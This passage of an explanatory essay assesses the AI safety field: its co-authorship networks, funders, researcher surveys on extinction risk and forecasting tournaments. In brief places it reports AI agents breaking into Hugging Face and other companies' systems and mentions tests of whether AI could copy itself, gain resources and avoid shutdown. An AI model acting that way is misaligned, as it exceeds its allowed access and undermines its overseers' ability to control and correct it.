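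Another problem is how the calculation treats authors with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. The calculation must therefore either omit the mixed authors or assign each to a side, and both choices make the fields look more separate than people's publications suggest.

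Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 58% of the chains run through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, 52.9% still ran through the same 1%. Prolific authors link researchers within each field as well as between them, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. They also report that no chains run through the top 1% once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but this is inevitable because the 100 include all 46.

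Another of their measurements is more convincing. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. Authors in different fields are therefore about a fifth less likely to have a short connection, which is a real but modest gap.

AI ethics clusters in much the same way as AI safety. Without the 100 best-connected authors, its rate is slightly higher, at 75.9% against 74.4% for safety. If one links papers that share an author, instead of authors who share a paper, 61.6% of the links involving an ethics paper lead to another ethics paper. The equivalent figure for safety papers is 46.5%. Critics from AI ethics therefore can't treat clustering as a failing particular to AI safety. No one has shown that these rates are unusually high for research specialities, either. Cancer specialists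 and heart specialists presumably also write most of their papers with colleagues in their own field.

Separation from AI ethics is also different from separation from machine learning. Everyone in the study had published at an established conference, many of them at the largest machine-learning meetings. Testing whether safety researchers are cut off from the rest of the discipline would require counting their collaborations with the people who wrote the other 95,887 papers, which Roytburg and Miller collected and then set aside. That count would be more useful for judging the risk claims. An outside machine-learning researcher is well placed to spot a badly designed test of whether a model resists being switched off, while an ethics researcher is more likely to notice that a scenario ignores how governments, companies or workers would respond.

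The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the AI safety community publishes much of its most distinctive work. It also measures co-authorship rather than citations, which Roytburg and Miller considered too ambiguous. It can therefore miss the influence of AI ethics on safety researchers who use ideas from that field but never write papers with anyone in it.

### Problems that both fields study

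Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what researchers in AI ethics and AI safety write about. Their 1,770 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the publications of 35 laboratories and various individuals. The lack of such a conference is some evidence that AI safety is not isolated from machine learning, because safety researchers who want peer review have to submit their work to conferences that also cover other subjects.

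One of the two researchers then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks. Seven kinds of risk turned up prominently in both fields:

- systems whose decisions people can't interpret
- mistaken assumptions about what a system can or should do
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- failures when conditions differ from those in training
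- malicious use.

Ethics and safety researchers often approach the same problem differently. Ethics researchers want explanations that people can act on, such as a reason for refusing a loan that the applicant can use to decide what to change. Safety researchers more often want to know which computations inside a model to monitor.

Some topics are studied almost entirely by one side. Ethics researchers study the collection of data without consent and the use of algorithms to manage workers. Safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other. The risk claims depend heavily on topics like self-improvement and collusion, so the overlap between the fields brings little outside scrutiny to the most contested part of the argument.

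Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the wording of abstracts from year to year. The fields are becoming more alike, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers rather than the reverse. This may be because safety researchers now deal with more of the problems that AI causes in use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it may also be because more people write their abstracts with the same chatbots. Their labels have a weakness too, since nobody else repeated the coding to check whether a second reader would agree.

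In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think that the divide conflicts with safety researchers' own idea of their field. Many of these researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI. That definition covers work on bias, privacy and misinformation, yet safety organisations often treat such work as marginal and reserve the term for work on catastrophes. The two philosophers want a single field that judges each project on its merits. They point out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read and whom politicians consult as experts.

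A shared name wouldn't make specialists read each other's papers, but the point about politicians is strong. A legislator who invites "AI safety experts" to testify may hear a great deal about loss of control and nothing about a faulty benefits system, without realising that the label determined which experts were invited.

### How many people work on AI safety

According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 by September 2025, or around 40% a year. Roughly 600 of the 2025 total did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks.

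These are estimates from organisations' websites, with errors in both directions. The list counts Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It includes all 25 people at a Cambridge centre, though someone who works there said perhaps a quarter of the centre's work is relevant. It also includes 15 people at the AI Now Institute, one of the movement's critics. Another commenter objected that the count leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

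The conference papers suggest that this last group is large. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had published only on safety, about fifteen times the number of technical staff on the list. Their definition is much broader, and a single paper on making image recognition robust could qualify someone. Still, most people who publish on AI safety in this sense work outside the organisations that critics usually have in mind, so evidence that those organisations are insular does not show that safety research as a whole is insular.

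The organisations are growing quickly, though. AI safety research fellowship programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. This growth could bring in new ways of thinking, or it could fill the field with people who all took the same courses.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the largest private funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, lists the main donors:

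| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $30 million | At least $50 million |

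On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Using its 2025 figure instead of the bulletin's lowers the share to about 70%. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

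If the forecasts for 2026 are right, the share will fall to about 56% while the amount more than doubles. But the forecasts are rough: the bulletin's figure for Longview, for example, is just twice what Longview moved in the first half of the year. Some money may also appear twice, because large funders give to smaller ones.

The share in 2024 is harder to establish. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. This implies that they spent $450 million to $750 million on AI safety, and $168 million would be only 22% to 37% of that. Either other donors gave far more than the bulletin suggests, or the $168 million leaves out some of the funder's own AI grants, or the comparison with climate change is imprecise.

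Older totals for AI safety spending depend on what counts as safety. One estimate of about $9 million for all such spending in 2017 cannot include the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, granted to OpenAI that March. The grant was one of the funder's largest early ones, and OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, was trying to build AGI.

### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field had a second very large donor. By September, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes, including pandemic prevention. Its named grants for AI safety came to $18.7 million, and its total for AI safety was perhaps $32 million. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, received $6.6 million from the fund that year and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy.

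When Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. Other funders replaced part of this funding, and *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five grant-making bodies that had opened since the start of 2023.

The collapse of Bankman-Fried's funding is a crude test of whether people in the field worried about AI because they were paid to. The field nearly tripled in size over the next three years, so his money was not the only reason for their concern. But most could hope for a grant from another donor who shared their concerns, and nobody has seen what would happen if all such donors withdrew at once.

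### Governments as funders and employers

Among grants with a published recipient and amount, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Britain committed £100 million to AI safety that year, and the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union also started programmes. Government programmes total about $340 million on this count.

The funders' own totals contradict this finding. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. Published grants for 2024 show only about $28 million of its spending on technical safety, a sixth of the $168 million it reports, although the larger figure also covers security and training. Some of the government money is also for future years, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars, which cover five years. Governments have become important funders, but private donors still provide more.

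Governments also employ some of these people. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office account for 125 of the roughly 1,100 staff in the count for 2025. Some government employees trained in programmes that private donors support. Coefficient Giving says that people who took courses from its grantee BlueDot Impact now work at the British institute and the United Nations, and that alumni of MATS, the research training programme, work in the US government, but it doesn't say how many.

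The Horizon fellowship, which Open Philanthropy has funded, pays specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Unlike people who take a course and later get a government job, these fellows are still paid from outside the government. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Washington since the 1970s. But a fellow who helps to draft a law on AI could be influential even if there are very few such fellows, so the public should know who pays them and what they work on.

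### What a dominant funder can influence

A funder with 70% of the money can decide which questions get attention without telling anyone what to conclude. If it pays for a hundred studies of whether models deceive their users and none of whether they treat benefit claimants fairly, there will be many more papers about deception, regardless of which problem is more serious.

Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more productive, and says it was glad that a smaller fund had already begun to support such work. When one donor dominates, its misjudgements affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides "a concentrated share" of the money and wants other donors to correct its blind spots. It also says that many of the groups it supports want to get most of their money elsewhere.

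Funding can distort the evidence even if nobody asks for a particular answer. Suppose twenty teams test for a dangerous behaviour that doesn't exist, and each team's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will report finding it. If the funder then gives larger grants to the teams that report it and lets the other grants lapse, the literature will look alarming even though everyone acted in good faith. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for replications and for publishing negative results.

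The main funder tolerates some unwelcome answers, as its prize to the organisers of the forecasting tournament showed. It is also now trying to recruit outsiders. Twelve days after their first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the main investigator, which gets money out quickly but leaves fewer chances to question an assumption.

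The next large source of money may be shares in AI companies. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. His projection covers all causes, and the money is not committed to AI safety.

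Stan's main example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Because Redwood has grants from Coefficient Giving, it doesn't have to live on fees from companies it investigates. But Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI will increasingly depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, complains more pointedly about who backs the groups that issue warnings. Such a financial link is a good reason to check a group's work, but it doesn't show who chose the conclusions.

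The grant-maker Austin Chen has asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less useful in such a world. This is reasonable if the companies fail because AI stops improving, but much less reassuring if investors lose money while the models keep getting more capable, because safety researchers would then lose their funding while the danger they study was still growing.

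## Surveys of who believes the risk claims

If the movement's ideology or money produced the risk claims, people who neither share the ideology nor receive the money should mostly reject them. AI researchers outside the movement are good people to ask because they understand the technology, and most would keep their jobs if everyone stopped worrying about its risks.

### What published AI researchers answer

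Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times. The latest survey, conducted in 2024 and published in 2026, had 1,580 respondents who had presented papers at large AI conferences. According to Alexander, over half of them gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

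It isn't clear that the worry has grown. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the 2024 figure comes from the wording that produced 51% in 2023, opinion has hardly changed.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic on balance and also took the possibility of disaster seriously. Such people seem to be common, though they fit poorly into either side of the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists.

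### How wording changes the numbers

Grace and her colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The answers in 2023 were:

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

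The estimates in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity. They are probably higher because naming a particular route to disaster made the disaster easier to imagine. The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

In the same survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but not of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording of the questions rather than reporting a settled forecast.

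Some respondents may also have written 5% to mean "very unlikely", and would have accepted 0.01% if someone had suggested it. This could plausibly explain the median, but it is less likely to explain all the answers of 10% or more, and a large share of the sample gave such answers under every wording.

### The people who didn't reply

According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote in 2023 to everyone it could contact who had published in any of six leading venues, about 20,000 people, and offered to pay them for taking part in its survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% completed the survey.

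Because so many of the invited researchers did not reply, a difference in willingness to reply could greatly skew the results. For example, if half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among everyone invited would be a third.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is smaller than that. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few quit over the questions about extinction. People in the AI safety community were probably more willing than most to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if half of all respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and that half included everyone with this interest, removing them would leave 44% of the others giving at least 10%.

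Some sceptics certainly stayed away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he objected to how the survey framed its questions. Based on a small informal poll, Grace thought such objections might account for about one in ten non-respondents. If all of those objectors would have given less than 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, a 50% share giving at least 10% would fall to about 46%.

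Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but those who did gave a higher median risk, so their low response rate made the survey's results slightly less alarming.

At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a question adapted from Grace's before the speakers began. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of this difference to the kind of people who attend such events. The attendees also answered a slightly different question, more than two years after the researchers.

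A team at University College London drew the opposite conclusion from a still larger survey of over 4,000 researchers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not". AI Impacts puts its response rate at only 4%, so it is at least as exposed to bias as the smaller one. The two conclusions may conflict less than they appear to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

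### Whether commitments predict the belief

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, compared people inside the AGI movement with people outside it. In 2012 and 2013 they questioned four groups: people who had attended AGI conferences, people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Many people at the philosophy conference distrusted bold claims, and a keynote speaker was Hubert Dreyfus, who had been criticising the field for decades.

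Müller and Bostrom asked how human-level machine intelligence would turn out if it ever came. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance of an existential catastrophe, compared with 18% for the philosophers and theorists, 8% for the most-cited researchers and 6% for the Greek researchers. The AGI group's higher figure is what a critic would predict if commitment to AGI produced the fear, but the philosophers and theorists also gave a fairly high figure despite their doubts about the movement's claims. Perhaps people who enjoy abstract arguments are more easily persuaded by them, whatever they think of AGI. The averages are rough because only 29 of the most-cited researchers and 26 of the Greek ones replied.

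For a more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool that people could control, thought the risks were overstated, and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

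The clusters overlapped. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than Yudkowsky believes.

Field also asked how well people knew the ideas behind the warnings. One of them is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. It is a central step in the argument for AI risk, yet 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to a third of respondents in this sense. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

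The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field infers that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may be good advice, but the correlation could have other causes. People who are already worried read more about the subject, and people who spend time with the AI safety community pick up both its worries and its vocabulary. One of the four concepts Field tested was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for giving a machine the values that people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. Knowing that phrase suggests that someone has read Yudkowsky, and an expert in machine learning could easily work without knowing it.

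The sample provides little evidence about safety researchers themselves. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh (4.71, for instance, is 33 ÷ 7), so they apparently come from seven people. Most of these researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, with which Field is affiliated.

Commitment to the movement seems to raise people's estimates of the risk considerably. In February 2026, 59 leading people in the AI safety and existential-risk communities gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, five times the median that AI researchers gave to the general question in 2023. But the researchers' 5% is still an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry, and membership in the movement doesn't explain it.

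None of these figures separates the movement's commitments from one another. More than a third of LessWrong's readers don't favour consequentialist ethics, so one way to do this would be to compare them with the readers who do. If both groups worried equally about AI, consequentialism would be a poor explanation of their worry.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Surveys record disagreement but don't show whether discussion would reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to find out by asking people who disagreed about AI to work together, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

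The study followed the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, where specialists and generalists had differed widely. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven specialists who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events such as elections and wars. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is.

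The participants discussed the reasons for their views and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

To get from the sceptics' estimate to the other group's, a person would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not:

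(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) ≈ 208.

The participants could not think of any event before 2030 that would have nearly as much effect. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a clear "yes" could have a larger effect.

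The groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon machines would become powerful enough to do such harm. But part of the apparent agreement comes from the wider definition of harm, since the thousand-year question also covered milder disasters than the one about 2100.

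Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reported that the participants also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. People who start from the fact that predictions of human extinction have always been wrong will want very strong evidence before accepting another, while those who start from the idea that humans are about to build something cleverer than themselves will want strong evidence that it is safe. After weeks of discussion, the participants still hadn't settled which starting point was right.

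The concerned participants spent weeks talking to intelligent people who disagreed, understood their objections and stayed worried. This counts against the critics' explanation that believers are afraid because they have only talked to each other. The sceptics also heard the best case for alarm and stayed unconvinced, which counts equally against the view that sceptics simply haven't read the arguments.

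### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. They built their reputations in universities and mainstream machine learning, outside LessWrong and effective altruism. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio also began to campaign about them, but LeCun dismisses them.

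Alexander quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as about 50% and LeCun's as zero. It takes such figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. People may not be willing to defend in detail a number they offered in an interview.

Hinton and Bengio's change of mind is more informative than their fame. Both had worked on the technology for decades and had every reason to hope it would turn out well. They became alarmed as the systems improved, which is how people respond to evidence. Longtermism and transhumanism do not explain the timing well, since both ideas had been around for years.

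They drew on existing arguments for alarm, though. Gebru pointed out that Bengio's writing about rogue AI cites Bostrom, so his agreement with the movement is not fully independent. It still has some value, because he was unusually well qualified to notice if the movement's ideas made no sense when applied to real neural networks.

LeCun, who is as well qualified as Hinton, has long argued that a desire to dominate comes from evolution and has no necessary connection with intelligence, so engineers can build intelligent machines without it. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that power would be useful for almost any goal. Neither man's knowledge of neural networks settles this disagreement.

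LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which gives him a motive for optimism. But he rejected the warnings long before he founded it, while he worked at Meta, and his view deserves the same hearing as those of people with a motive for alarm. Three people are also a very small sample. Reporters are more likely to write about a famous scientist who regrets his work than about one who doesn't, so readers will hear about most scientists like Hinton but few who never changed their minds.

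### Where the worry came from

Grace's respondents may still have picked up the worry from the movement, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014 and by 2023 most people who followed the news had heard the claim that AI might kill everyone.

In 2023, Grace's team separated out respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so devoted readers of Yudkowsky can't have produced that number.

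The check also weakens the survey, because people who can barely remember thinking about a question are unlikely to have a valuable opinion on it, even one free of ideology. Researchers who have studied the arguments closely are better informed, but they are also the most likely to have learned about them from the movement. The most useful survey would include many people who had examined the arguments carefully without first wanting to believe them, but such people are scarce.

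AI Impacts reports that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, so publicity after the release of ChatGPT can't explain it. But AI advanced enormously in those seven years, and a carefully considered estimate would probably have changed. The constant figure may express only a general feeling that disaster is unlikely but possible.

Public opinion is even harder to treat as independent. In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans in one poll said there was a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The poll followed a series of warnings from people in the industry. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls and found that between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too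 fast or should slow down. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, although few people in either party are transhumanists. The public had also just heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and people who want AI to slow down may be worried about those break-ins or about jobs rather than extinction.

### Whether AI researchers are experts on extinction

A machine-learning researcher knows how engineers train a system and how often it does something they didn't intend. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires judging whether companies would notice a problem in time, whether governments would cooperate and how much damage a hostile system could do in the physical world. Publishing at a leading conference doesn't qualify someone to answer those questions.

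AI Impacts doesn't claim that its respondents can forecast reliably. Grace defends the survey by pointing out that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax. The answers show that claim was false. She adds that any policy on AI rests on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than unstated ones. Both points are sound even if the median answer is inaccurate.

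Researchers' judgments are more reliable when the question is closer to their work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about whether it would lead to the runaway improvement that Good had described. Because they all do AI research, they can judge which parts of it a machine could take over, even if they can't say what would happen to the world afterwards.

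Academic caution may also make researchers sound less worried than they are, which could partly explain their low estimates of risk. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic describes an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, where topics included stopping a future AI from using space probes to take over most of the universe. The academics there disliked such speculation. Their field had lost credibility when earlier researchers promised too much, and its members had learned to value rigorous results over predictions.

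That caution has become harder to maintain because few AI researchers can now name a concrete task they are sure machines won't manage soon. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, some academics say when asked that AI is bound to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but then go on living much as before.

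## Predictions checked against events

Surveys show what people expect of AI, but testing those expectations requires comparing past forecasts with what happened. The AGI movement and its critics have made forecasts about how fast AI will improve, whether AI systems will misbehave, and whether AI will kill or disempower everyone. Events have settled many of the forecasts about speed and a few about misbehaviour, but none about extinction. The record therefore helps in judging the extinction forecasts only if people who were right about speed or misbehaviour are also more likely to be right about extinction.

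### Dates that passed

The movement's early predictions did badly. Yudkowsky's target date of 2010 passed without a self-improving machine. He also wrongly expected programmers to write a mind according to his theory of intelligence, whereas today's systems learn from enormous amounts of data. In 1993 Vinge wrote that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, although he had also said he would be surprised if it happened after 2030. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions of futurists such as Kurzweil. He recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong.

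Overconfidence about AI is older than the movement, though. In 1965, about twenty-five years before the Extropians' mailing list began, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. So a person might expect too much of computers for reasons unrelated to transhumanism.

According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of five prominent forecasts that had come due by August 2026 was right. The correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei had expected it to write 90% of code by then, and Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. But the website selects "the loudest"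 predictions, which tend to be bold, so it leaves out people who quietly underestimate AI.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A fairer test collects forecasts before anyone knows which will come true. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Outcomes as far off as 2100 could not be used to award prizes, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers.

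The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups nearly agreed about nuclear war and differed most about AI. AI specialists gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%.

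The specialists were unrepresentative of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the specialists dropped out before the end. If those who found the exercise silly were the most likely to leave, those who stayed were more worried than specialists in general. The tournament therefore partly compared people close to the movement with people outside it, which makes it more useful for judging the movement but less useful for judging what experts think.

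Four months of discussion changed few minds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's later study of eleven worried and eleven sceptical forecasters had the same result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noticed that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong.

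This may be right, but a more innocent explanation is that someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it outdoes people would forecast an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2080. That doesn't explain another finding, that the most worried people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who spend most of their time with others who agree with them could easily make that mistake.

The tournament's organisers also found that estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Members of the public gave a median probability of extinction of 5% when asked for a percentage, but one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when asked for odds. Staff at the institute expected the format to affect practised forecasters much less, but had not tested this.

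### How the forecasters did

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
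| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The specialists had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The specialists' true advantage is far smaller than the roughly 65 to one obtained by multiplying the four ratios, because the results are not independent evidence. All four happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected.

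The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Specialists had also expected rapid progress in green technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI happened to progress rapidly. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple program that assumed existing trends would continue.

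Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction, which is the most important result for the risk claims. It is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because only a few of the settled questions concerned AI and the participants were all fairly skilled. But it means that accuracy in the tournament is not yet a reason to trust one forecaster's estimate of the danger over another's.

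The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) graded a later set of forecasts, including his own. Todd belongs to the movement, as a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too cautious. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic. When they promised something in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

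| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a major open maths problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
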